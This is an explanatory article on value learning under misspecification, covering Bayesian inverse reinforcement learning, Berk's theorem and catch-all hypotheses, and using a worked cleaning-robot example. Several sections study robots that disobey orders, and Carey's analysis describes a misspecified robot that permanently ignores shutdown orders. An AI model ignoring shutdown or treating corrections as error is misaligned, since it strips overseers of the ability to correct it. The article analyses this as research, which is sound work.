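# Catch-all hypotheses and awareness growth in value learning

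## Value learning and the values a learner has not conceived

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what people want. Designers can seldom write down a person's values completely enough for a machine to act on them, but they can build a value learner, which treats the person's behaviour, corrections and orders as evidence of her values and acts on what it infers. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) connects this approach to three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

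A value learner begins with a hypothesis space, a set of values that the person might have. If she cares about something outside that set, the learner has no correct explanation for her objections and will fit them to an incorrect one. Researchers call it misspecification when the hypothesis space leaves out the truth about her values or about how she behaves. One possible remedy is to reserve some probability for the hypothesis that every listed candidate is wrong. Whether that helps depends on how the learner draws its conclusions.

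### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone act and searches for the reward function she seems to be maximising. Bajgar and colleagues list applications in robotics, Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic, but they note that the methods used in these applications generally return a single reward function.

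A person's behaviour is rarely consistent with only one reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir illustrated this with a toy world of four states, where a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same behaviour. They proposed assigning a probability to every candidate reward function and updating those probabilities after each of the person's actions.

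The procedure starts from a prior, P(θ), which gives the probability of each candidate θ before any observation. It also needs a model of how people choose, P(D | θ), which gives the probability that someone with values θ would produce the observed behaviour D. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the observation. The denominator P(D) is the sum of P(D | θ) × P(θ) over all candidates, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to one even when every candidate fits badly. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time and that her choices are independent of one another given her reward function, so the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices.

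To act, the learner has to turn this spread of probabilities into one decision. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A value that no candidate contains adds nothing to that average.

### The noisily rational person

Suppose the choice model required people always to pick the best option. A single slip would then rule out the true reward function for good. The usual repair is to let people err, and to make costly errors rarer than cheap ones. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, describe such a person as noisily rational, and give the probability that she chooses option a in situation s as

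P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; θ) / β)

Here Q is the total reward, according to θ, that she can expect if she takes option a now and acts optimally afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each option is the expression on the right divided by its sum over all the options open to her. The parameter β sets how often she errs. As β approaches zero, she always picks the best option, and as β grows without limit, she picks at random.

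Suppose a robot that fetches drinks considers two hypotheses about its owner's taste. Either she values coffee one unit more than tea, or she values tea one unit more than coffee. With β = 1, the robot expects an owner who prefers coffee to order it 73% of the time. If it starts with even odds, one order for coffee raises the probability of the coffee hypothesis to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. With β = 10, it expects her to order coffee only about 52% of the time, so her first order raises the probability to just 52%. A higher β means the robot assumes her choices are more random, so it learns less from each one.

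Papers in this literature use β in opposite ways. Milli and colleagues divide by it, so a larger β means a more random person, and the rest of this discussion follows that convention. Bajgar and colleagues multiply by it, so a larger β means a more rational person, and Ramachandran and Amir do the same with a parameter they call α. If two options differ by one unit and β = 2, the person picks the better option 62% of the time when β divides and 88% when it multiplies. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking whether choices become fully rational or random as the parameter goes to zero.

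The formula applies to far more than drink orders. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback amount to a choice from a set of options, even when the options are not stated. A person who switches a robot off, for example, could have done nothing, so she has chosen to have the robot stop at that moment rather than carry on as planned. The robot can conclude that she probably prefers that it stop. Accepting or rejecting a proposal fits the same pattern. Jeon and colleagues caution that when the set of options is only implicit, the robot may get the set wrong and draw worse conclusions about the reward. They also justify the formula's exponential form. Among all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a given distance of the best, it has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that average.

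Developers use the same model when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their verdicts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the standard version makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward, which is the two-option case of the formula above. They add that practitioners typically hold β constant. A fixed β treats every departure from the model as uniform random noise. They object that real departures are often systematic, because cognitive biases push many people's judgements the same way.

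Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's values from orders and acts on the posterior average of those values. They prove that, in their simplified setting, the second robot never does worse in expectation on any round. Its advantage comes entirely from the occasions when it disobeys. Their example is a self-driving car, which should give way when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A value learner will therefore overrule some objections by design. For the proof, they assume that the robot's model is right, but they think a model of something as complex as human preferences will almost certainly be wrong.

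### Being unsure and being unaware

A value learner's probabilities express uncertainty among values it already knows about. For example, a shopping assistant buying ingredients for a cake may not know whether its customer wants vanilla or chocolate. Both are among its candidates, so it can give each a probability, and it can probably find out which is right by asking the customer.

Being unaware of a value is different from being uncertain about it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm down towards the table, because she wants cups kept low. None of the robot's candidate objectives involves the distance to the table, so the robot cannot assign a probability to her caring about it. Bobu and colleagues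 observe that even methods that track uncertainty carefully estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

Making the list of possible goals longer does not remove the difficulty. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft, and there are on the order of 10^400 possible goals. All of them are houses, so none describes a player who cares about something other than the house. Assistance games are formal models in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to infer. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier work on these games also assumes the goal comes from a set that the designers fixed in advance. Real requests do not fit this assumption. In their example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, narrows this to a vanilla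 cake for twelve, and mentions only after a clarifying question that it must contain no dairy.

In a third condition, between these two, an agent cannot name what it has missed but knows that it may have missed something. Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of unawareness* (2017) models decision makers who expect to learn things they cannot yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of a policy-maker considering solar radiation management, a technique for countering climate change. Even if every consequence she can list favours going ahead, she may still hold back, because new technologies on that scale have brought consequences nobody had listed, many of them bad.

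Steele and Stefánsson use a practical definition of awareness, on which an agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An early industrialist with no concept of a global greenhouse effect and a job-seeker who knows that health matters but forgets to consider it both count as unaware. Similarly, a robot whose microphone records every sound in the house is unaware of quiet as a value if none of its candidate reward functions has a term for quiet.

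Steele and Stefánsson take the agent's own values as given and study her ignorance of the world. A value learner is ignorant of someone else's values, but for the learner those values are facts about the world like any others. Steele and Stefánsson's account of unlisted contingencies should therefore apply to unlisted values too.

### None of the above

The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the explicitly stated hypotheses is true. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can grasp it as the sum of all remaining possibilities, and prefer a "subjective catch-all" that stands for whatever she suspects she has left out but cannot specify.

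Awareness growth occurs when an agent becomes able to represent a new possibility or a finer distinction. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a woman choosing between renting and buying has thought only about whether the rent will rise. She then realises that the landlord might sell the rented flat, which is an expansion of her awareness. Next, she splits the scenarios in which she buys according to whether interest rates go up, which is a refinement.

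A value learner with a catch-all can shift probability to it when the listed candidates fit the evidence badly. If awareness growth later supplies the missing value, the learner can move that probability to a more specific hypothesis. (How the older probabilities should change is in dispute; the best-known rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves their ratios.) But under Bayes' rule, an observation changes the balance between two hypotheses only if they give it different probabilities. An objection can therefore count in favour of a missing value only if the learner expects objections to differ in number or kind when a value is missing. "None of the above" does not by itself include such an expectation, so the question is when, and with what additions, it allows a learner to treat an objection as evidence of a missing value.

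### A robot that cleans in the evening

In an invented example, a household robot proposes a cleaning plan each evening, and the person it works for either accepts it or objects. The robot has two hypotheses about her.

| Hypothesis | What she cares about | Evenings on which it predicts an objection |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Speed only | 10% |
| H2 | Speed and wear on the floor | 30% |

Neither rate is zero, because a noisily rational person sometimes turns down a plan that suits her. Applied strictly, the choice formula would give each plan its own probability of an objection, depending on how fast the plan is and how hard it is on the floor. The example instead uses one fixed rate for each hypothesis and treats the evenings as independent, to keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

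She actually minds noise near a sleeping child. The robot has no feature for noise, so no weighting of speed against floor wear can express what she wants. This is unawareness in the strict sense. Over ten evenings she objects six times, more often than either hypothesis predicts. A robot with only these two hypotheses may interpret her objections as mistakes, although they are not.

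## How a closed set of hypotheses explains disagreement away

Suppose the cleaning robot starts with a probability of 2/3 that the person it works for cares only about speed (H1) and 1/3 that she cares about both speed and wear on the floor (H2). It has no catch-all. She then objects on six evenings out of ten.

An objection is three times as probable under H2 as under H1 (30% against 10%), so each one multiplies the odds in favour of H2 by 3. An evening without an objection multiplies them by 7/9 (70% against 90%). The odds start at 1 to 2, so after ten evenings the odds in favour of H2 are

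1/2 × 3⁶ × (7/9)⁴ ≈ 133

to 1, which puts the probability of H2 at about 99.3%.

Yet H2 predicts only three objections in ten evenings, half the number she made. If H2 were true, fewer than 5% of ten-evening runs would contain six or more objections. If H1 were true, only about one run in 7,000 would. The robot is nearly certain of H2, despite its poor fit, because the only alternative fits even worse. It will choose plans that spare the floor and treat her extra objections as errors, and it will reduce the noise only by accident.

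Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with one another but doesn't check whether any of them fits. Its denominator could be used for such a check. Before the first evening, the two hypotheses together gave exactly six objections a probability of about 1.2%. But if both hypotheses had made her record a thousand times less probable, the robot would still have put H2 at 99.3%.

More evidence makes the problem worse. The table supposes that she goes on objecting on 60% of evenings.

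| Evenings | Objections | Probability the robot gives H2 | Chance of at least that many objections if H2 were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 89% | 16% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 12 | 99.997% | 0.5% |

### Where belief settles when the truth is missing

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where this process leads. His theorem relies on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts data that come from some other source. If p* is the true distribution of observations and p_θ is the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts, the divergence is

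D(p* ‖ p_θ) = Σ p*(x) × log( p*(x) / p_θ(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. When the truth lies outside the hypothesis space, the posterior probability gathers on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) sets out the conditions for a simple version. The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. There are finitely many possible observations and hypotheses. Every hypothesis gives every possible observation positive probability, and the prior gives every hypothesis positive probability. The cleaning robot meets these conditions as long as the person objects at a steady rate.

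The theorem follows from averaging. Each evening adds an amount, which may be negative, to the log odds of H2 over H1, and over many evenings the average amount approaches H1's divergence minus H2's. At a true rate of 60%, the divergence is 0.75 for H1 and 0.19 for H2, using natural logarithms. The difference of 0.56 means that a typical evening multiplies the odds in favour of H2 by about 1.75, for as long as the robot keeps watching.

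H1 and H2 are equally close to the truth if she objects on about 18.6% of evenings. At any higher rate, the robot eventually becomes certain of H2, whether she objects one evening in five or every evening, so its final belief does not reflect how badly H2 fits. At the exact rate at which the two are equally close, its belief would keep swinging between near-certainty in H1 and near-certainty in H2. Berk allowed for such cases, in which the posterior can concentrate on several hypotheses without converging to any fixed division of probability among them.

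A richer hypothesis space does not by itself avoid this outcome. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to spaces that a finite number of parameters cannot describe. The posterior still gathers near the closest points to which the prior gives weight. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) showed by example that such results need more than the usual assumption that the prior gives weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis.

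The assumption of independent observations is harder to defend for a value learner, because its own behaviour affects what people object to. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers such learners and finds that their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth given the actions they have been taking. If the plans that spare the floor are also quieter, her objections might fall to around 30%, and H2 would then look correct. The person may also change, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the way she chooses stays fixed.

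Updating more cautiously sometimes helps. Bervoets and colleagues study a learner that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian posterior, and moves less as observations accumulate. They prove that its predictions converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian learner ends up with the best single hypothesis. If the person objected on 20% of evenings, the cautious robot would come to weight H1 and H2 equally and predict 20%, which is correct, but it would still have no hypothesis about noise. In the example, the cautious robot also ends up with H2, because no mixture of 10% and 30% reaches 60%.

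### Obedience and value

Berk's theorem describes what a learner comes to believe. Milli and colleagues studied what happens to the person when the learner acts on such beliefs. In their supervision game, a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. In each round she orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses which action to take. A list of numbers, called features, describes each action, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The robot has to learn the weights.

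Obedience here is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage is the extra reward it can expect to earn compared with following every order. If the robot's model is right, the robot gradually learns to follow only the orders that are best, and its advantage rises to the maximum. That maximum is higher when the person errs more, but the robot takes longer to reach it because her orders are less informative. If she never errs, the best robot always obeys.

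Their simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, with weights and features that varied at random. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the orders so far most probable, without any prior. Milli and colleagues then gave it the wrong features:

- **Surplus features.** With extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model. It still reached the maximum advantage, since the true weights remained among those it could learn.
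- **Missing features.** With too few features, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its advantage could turn negative, so that the person would have been better off with a robot that followed every order.

They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. This advice is sensible, but designers can add only the features they think of.

One of their examples shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. The robot considers two features and can take three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights are θ₁ and θ₂, the actions earn −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best when θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, the first is best when it is negative, and all three tie when it is zero. The second action is never strictly best, so, ties aside, the robot will never carry it out. The person may have a good reason for ordering it,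 for example that the other two would wake a child. But the robot could learn at most from repeated orders that the weights sum to roughly zero, which would mean that she hardly cares which action it takes.

### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues used this kind of disobedience as a warning sign that a robot may have the wrong features. They proved that a maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order will follow it if some set of weights makes the ordered action best. The proof requires a generous cap on the size of the weights, because without one the estimate does not exist. If the robot has the right features, it should rarely receive an order that no weights make best.

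The test begins with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order. For each order, the robot estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether the ordered action is best under those weights. If too many orders fail the check, the robot concludes that it is probably missing features and goes on obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

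The test works only because the robot uses maximum likelihood. A learner that averages over a posterior may reject a sensible first order because its prior favors a different action, so its disobedience does not show that anything is missing. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could replace the test for such a learner. Maximum likelihood is also more robust to a wrong β. The error rescales the estimated weights without changing the robot's choices, whereas it can change the choices of a posterior-averaging learner. However, Milli and colleagues prove that the posterior-averaging learner is optimal when the model is right.

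The test checks one order at a time, so it can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. Each action can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its features. Some set of weights makes an action best if its point is a corner of the shape that all the points form together. Three points in a plane form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and similarly, ten random points in nine dimensions form a shape with ten corners. In these simulations, a robot with nine of the ten features could therefore explain any single order and would always pass the test. The cleaning robot has a similar problem, because each objection is ordinary on its own and only the number of objections is unusual. Later methods can take the whole record into account by estimating how rational the person seems under the best available hypothesis.

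Carey (2017) raised another objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Suppose a person keeps choosing a good action over a bad one, but the robot's model treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts her choices perfectly during the trial period. Afterwards it performs the bad action every time, because its model counts this as doing what she does. If the good action was switching the robot off, the robot will permanently ignore her shutdown orders.

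### Ignoring an order to shut down

Carey's main argument concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an earlier name for assistance games. Other researchers had used a model called the off-switch game to argue that a machine unsure of a person's values has reason to let her switch it off. Carey replied that this reason disappears if the machine's model is wrong.

In his first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, but the robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely. In 10% of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is at least 2 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she orders. In half of these games, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and she loses 50.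 These losses lower her average result by 2.5, and no game can earn her more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever she does.

Giving her the option to shut the robot down, for a reward of zero, does not help. The faulty robot still expects a reward of at least 2 from carrying on, so shutting down is not the right choice under either of its hypotheses. Carey's robot assumes that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time, but it can explain a shutdown order only as a random slip. It therefore learns nothing about θ from the order.

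If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second and earns nothing, so her average is 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which she can shut it down. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down makes even a working robot do so, and the person gains nothing. Carey also tried giving it a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down, but the result depended on whether avoiding the button slightly lowered or slightly raised the robot's reward. He concluded that shutdown should rely on a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify, and that the robot should have no incentive to disable it.

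The best reply is in the comments on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post. A contributor to the post accepts that misspecification is a real problem but points out that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly. As far as he knows, the creators of CIRL never claimed that it would keep a machine open to correction under Carey's assumptions. He also doubts that strict obedience is desirable, since a robot that asks permission before every minor action would be a poor assistant. He would prefer one that asks when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

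This is a fair answer to the sign error, which is a bug. It is less convincing for a missing value, because careful programming will not supply a value that nobody has thought of. The cleaning robot also lacks calibrated uncertainty when it gives H2 a probability of 99.3%. The contributor recognises this difficulty, noting that a machine convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream will not revise that belief when she asks for chocolate.

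### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives guarantees for learners whose models are slightly wrong. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) studies a learner that models the reward as a weighted sum of known features. If the true reward differs from the best such sum by no more than a fixed amount on average, the learner can keep a version of its performance guarantee by widening its confidence bounds. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a demonstrator acts on a reward function close to the true one, the learned reward does about as well as the demonstrator, apart from estimation error. If the demonstrator errs more or less often than the learner assumes, only the scale of the learned reward changes, much as Milli and colleagues found for maximum likelihood.

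Both guarantees require a limit on how wrong the model can be. The cleaning robot's model has no such limit, because the noise it cannot represent may matter to her more than anything it can represent.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines people who rate a situation partly by what it leads to, as someone might value money for what it buys. A standard reward learner then confuses what people want as a means with what they want for its own sake. The paper proves that, in a simple example, even slight confusion of this kind leads to severely misaligned behaviour.

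*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It writes the learned reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is some other feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α is the share of the reward that tracks q. Training raises the probability of responses with a high r, including those that score well only because of s. The paper gives an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed to predict acceptance well.

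Some difficulties remain even when the hypothesis space contains the truth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an order can leave a learner unsure of the true goal even if the person makes no mistakes, because the same order may also be best for another goal. Suppose an order is the only best one under the true goal but is tied for best with one other order under a rival goal. A learner that starts with even odds on the two goals and expects the person to choose at random between tied orders will give the true goal a probability of 2/3. Further orders can resolve this uncertainty, whereas the cleaning robot will never discover the noise by watching for longer.

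A hypothesis space can also lose values. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can modify their own hypothesis spaces. An agent that modifies its space to improve a narrow measure of performance may discard distinctions that seem redundant, including those it needs to represent concepts such as consent or harm. It would then treat human corrections about these concepts as random error or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. If the cleaning robot had started with a feature for noise, it could have discarded that feature as redundant during a few months when the child was sleeping elsewhere.

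## What a catch-all hypothesis predicts

Suppose the cleaning robot now starts with a probability of 0.6 for H1 (the person cares only about speed), 0.3 for H2 (she cares about speed and wear on the floor) and 0.1 for a catch-all (both H1 and H2 are wrong). H1 is still twice as probable as H2, as it was without the catch-all. The person again objects on six evenings out of ten.

To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of her record under each hypothesis. It can calculate this for H1 and H2, which predict objections on 10% and 30% of evenings, but not for the catch-all, because knowing that H1 and H2 are both false doesn't determine how often she will object. The robot's designers have to add a prediction before it can update. The table shows three predictions they might add and the catch-all's resulting probability under each, starting from 10%.

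| What the catch-all predicts | Probability of exactly six objections in ten evenings | Catch-all after those ten evenings | Catch-all after twenty evenings with twelve objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections on 50% of evenings | 20.5% | 65% | 91% |
| All objection rates from 0% to 100%, weighted equally | 9.1% | 45% | 80% |
| Objections on 90% of evenings | 1.1% | 9% | 3% |

The observations and the reserved probability are the same in every row. In the first row, the probability of her exact sequence of answers is 0.5¹⁰, or about 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, under the catch-all, 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ under H2 and 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ under H1. Multiplying by the priors yields 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the catch-all's share of the total is 65%. For the second row, the robot averages θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ over all rates θ, which gives 1/2310, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. The average includes the rates of 10% and 30% that H1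 and H2 already cover, but two single points do not affect a continuous average.

A designer could reasonably choose 90%, since someone whose values the robot has completely missed might well object to almost everything. But with this prediction the catch-all becomes less probable, even though she objected far more often than H1 or H2 predicts, because a person who objects to 90% of plans would rarely accept four out of ten.

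The catch-all gains probability only if it gives the record a higher probability than the stated hypotheses do, taken together. For six objections in ten evenings, that threshold is about 1.2%. A catch-all with a fixed objection rate exceeds the threshold if the rate is between about 24% and just under 90%. The most favourable rate is 60%, which would raise the catch-all's probability to 69%.

Observing more evenings does not correct a badly chosen rate for the catch-all. A catch-all with a fixed rate is one more hypothesis, so Berk's theorem applies to it too. If she keeps objecting on 60% of evenings, a catch-all that predicts 90% is further from the truth than H2, which predicts 30% (a divergence of 0.31 against 0.19), and the robot will again become certain of H2.

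### Shimony, Earman and Salmon

Philosophers of science ran into this problem when they tried to describe scientific reasoning with Bayes' rule. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony made the catch-all part of the theory in his essay *Scientific Inference* (1970), though others, including the statistician Leonard Savage, had raised the idea before him. Shimony held that scientists should compare the seriously proposed hypotheses and add one more to cover everything else. In his position, which he called tempered personalism, probabilities are personal degrees of belief "tempered" by certain requirements, one of which is open-mindedness.

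Shimony thought that experience supports open-mindedness. Science has made progress, so a serious proposal deserves some probability. Science is also difficult, so each proposal deserves a fairly low one, which leaves a fairly high prior for the catch-all. But he advised against giving the catch-all a number. (The philosopher Paul Teller later attacked his general arguments for tempered personalism, and Shimony, in *Vindication*, conceded that the criticisms were forceful.)

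In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman described the catch-all as a "well" of probability for theories that nobody has yet thought of. Scientists draw a new theory's prior from the well and leave the probabilities of older theories unchanged. He was not satisfied with this picture, partly because each new theory would have less to draw on than the last. That worry is about the size of the catch-all's prior, which does not determine what the catch-all predicts.

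Wesley Salmon argued in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990) that the probability of the evidence under the catch-all is "utterly intractable". The catch-all is the claim that at least one of the hypotheses nobody is taking seriously, including those nobody has imagined, is true. Some of them would make the present evidence certain, but that does not settle how probable the evidence is under the whole collection. To work that out, one would have to guess the future history of science.

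Salmon therefore proposed to compare theories only with each other. For two theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E,

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

The catch-all does not appear in this equation, so nobody has to say what it predicts. In the cleaning example, the odds of H2 over H1 are about 133 to 1 in every row of the table, as they were without a catch-all. Salmon thought comparing hypotheses in this way was enough for science, since scientists give up an old theory only when they have a rival to replace it.

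One of Salmon's own examples shows that the ratio does not measure whether either theory is adequate. In the 1830s, David Brewster studied dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Supporters of neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain them. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at that point. His equation does not reflect this, because the ratio between two theories can take any value even when both fail. Similarly, the robot needs to know whether to trust H2, and it cannot determine that from H2's odds of 133 to 1 over H1.

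### The vocal and silent forms

The most careful definition of the catch-all comes from Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. They begin with the set Ω of all possible records, which for the robot means all sequences of acceptances and objections. A(Ω) is the collection of events that one can describe in terms of those records, such as six or more objections in the first ten evenings. They then take the set of all probability functions on these events:

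Θ = {P : A(Ω) → [0, 1] | P is a probability function}

Each member of Θ is a complete set of predictions, and a stated hypothesis is a set of one or more members. If Θ_N is the union of the N stated hypotheses, the catch-all is its complement, Θ \ Θ_N, which contains every complete set of predictions that no stated hypothesis includes.

H1 is a single member of Θ, the one that gives every evening an independent 10% chance of an objection. The catch-all contains a steady rate of 60%, but also rates that drift from month to month and rules under which she objects only at weekends. Wenmackers and Romeijn want the catch-all to be larger than the family of steady rates, so that a learner can later question whether the rate is steady.

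Their definition identifies a hypothesis only by its predictions, not by the theory behind them, which is awkward for value learning. Suppose the person's dislike of noise made her object on 30% of evenings, at random as far as the robot could tell. By this definition the robot would already have the true hypothesis, because H2 makes the same predictions. Observing more evenings would never move probability to the catch-all, even though the robot would be wrong about what she wants.

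Like Shimony, Wenmackers and Romeijn decline to give the catch-all a definite prior, and they also decline to give it a definite prediction. They offer two ways of proceeding without them. In the "vocal" form, the learner writes the missing quantities as symbols. It uses τ for the catch-all's prior and x(E) for the probability that the catch-all gives to evidence E, and it multiplies the priors of the stated hypotheses by 1 − τ so that everything still adds up to one. The catch-all's probability after the evidence is then

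P(catch-all | E) = τ x(E) / [(1 − τ) P(E | Θ_N) + τ x(E)]

Here P(E | Θ_N) is the probability of the evidence if one of the stated hypotheses is true. For the robot's ten evenings it is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. The robot cannot complete the calculation, because τ and x(E) have no values. It can still work out that H2 is 133 times as probable as H1, because these symbols cancel in comparisons between stated hypotheses, though only there.

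In the "silent" form, the learner assigns the catch-all no probability, not even a symbolic one, and makes every other probability conditional on Θ_N. The robot would then give H2 a probability of 99.3% if either H1 or H2 is true. The robot without a catch-all reached the same figure unconditionally. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their framework yields only conditional beliefs, a drawback they consider necessary to leave room for new theories. They recommend a hybrid in which the learner uses the silent form until someone proposes a new hypothesis, then switches to the vocal form to fit it in.

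The main objection to the vocal form comes from *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021), which distinguishes an unknown quantity from one that has no definite value. If τ has a value the learner does not know, that value still limits how much probability later hypotheses can take. For example, a robot that had reserved 0.1 could not later give a new hypothesis about noise a prior of 0.2. If τ has no definite value, it is unclear whether any such limit exists.

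The same criticism applies to x(E), where it matters more for the robot. Without a number for x(E), the robot could not treat ten objections out of ten as a stronger sign of a missing value than one.

Sterkenburg and de Heide prefer the silent form to the vocal one, because statisticians routinely calculate probabilities while only tentatively assuming that a model is right. A scientist can publish a conditional conclusion and leave readers to judge the condition, but the robot has to choose a plan for tomorrow. If it averages the candidate reward functions using its conditional probabilities, it will choose the same plan as a robot without a catch-all. In practice, a silent learner therefore also treats her extra objections as errors.

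With both forms, the learner's only clue that she is missing a hypothesis is that all the ones she has make the data very improbable. Wenmackers and Romeijn's running example is a food inspector who believes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in a dirty one. She tests five dishes and all five appear infected. The chance of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about three in ten thousand if it is dirty. Both figures are tiny, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Their model does not cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis. They suggest only that some statistical score might guide it.

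### A deliberately vague prediction

Designers who want the six objections to change the catch-all hypothesis's probability can give the hypothesis a deliberately vague prediction. In the second row of the table, for example, the robot weights every objection rate equally, so each possible total from zero to ten objections has the same probability, 1/11.

The article *Strictly confused* on Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, uses the same device for coins. Suppose fifteen flips produce thirteen heads. The hypothesis that the coin has some unknown bias gives the exact sequence a probability of 1 in 1,680, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives it 1 in 32,768. The flips therefore favour the first hypothesis by a factor of about 19.5, even though it does not specify the bias.

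A vague catch-all also loses probability when a stated hypothesis predicts the record well. If the person had objected on one evening out of ten, as H1 predicts, the catch-all would have fallen from 10% to about 3%. With three objections, as H2 predicts, it would have fallen to about 7%. The catch-all spreads its probability over many possible records, so a hypothesis that concentrates on the right ones gains probability at its expense. The catch-all's predictions also change with the evidence. After six objections in ten evenings, it gives an objection on the eleventh a probability of 58%.

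A catch-all can be vague in more than one way. Instead of weighting every rate equally, the designers could weight every possible ten-evening record equally. There are 1,024 records, so each would have a probability of 1/1,024, the same as the catch-all in the first row gives. Either choice could pass for a neutral starting point, but one takes the catch-all to 45% and the other to 65%. Weighting records equally also prevents the catch-all from learning, since it will predict objections half the time whatever she does.

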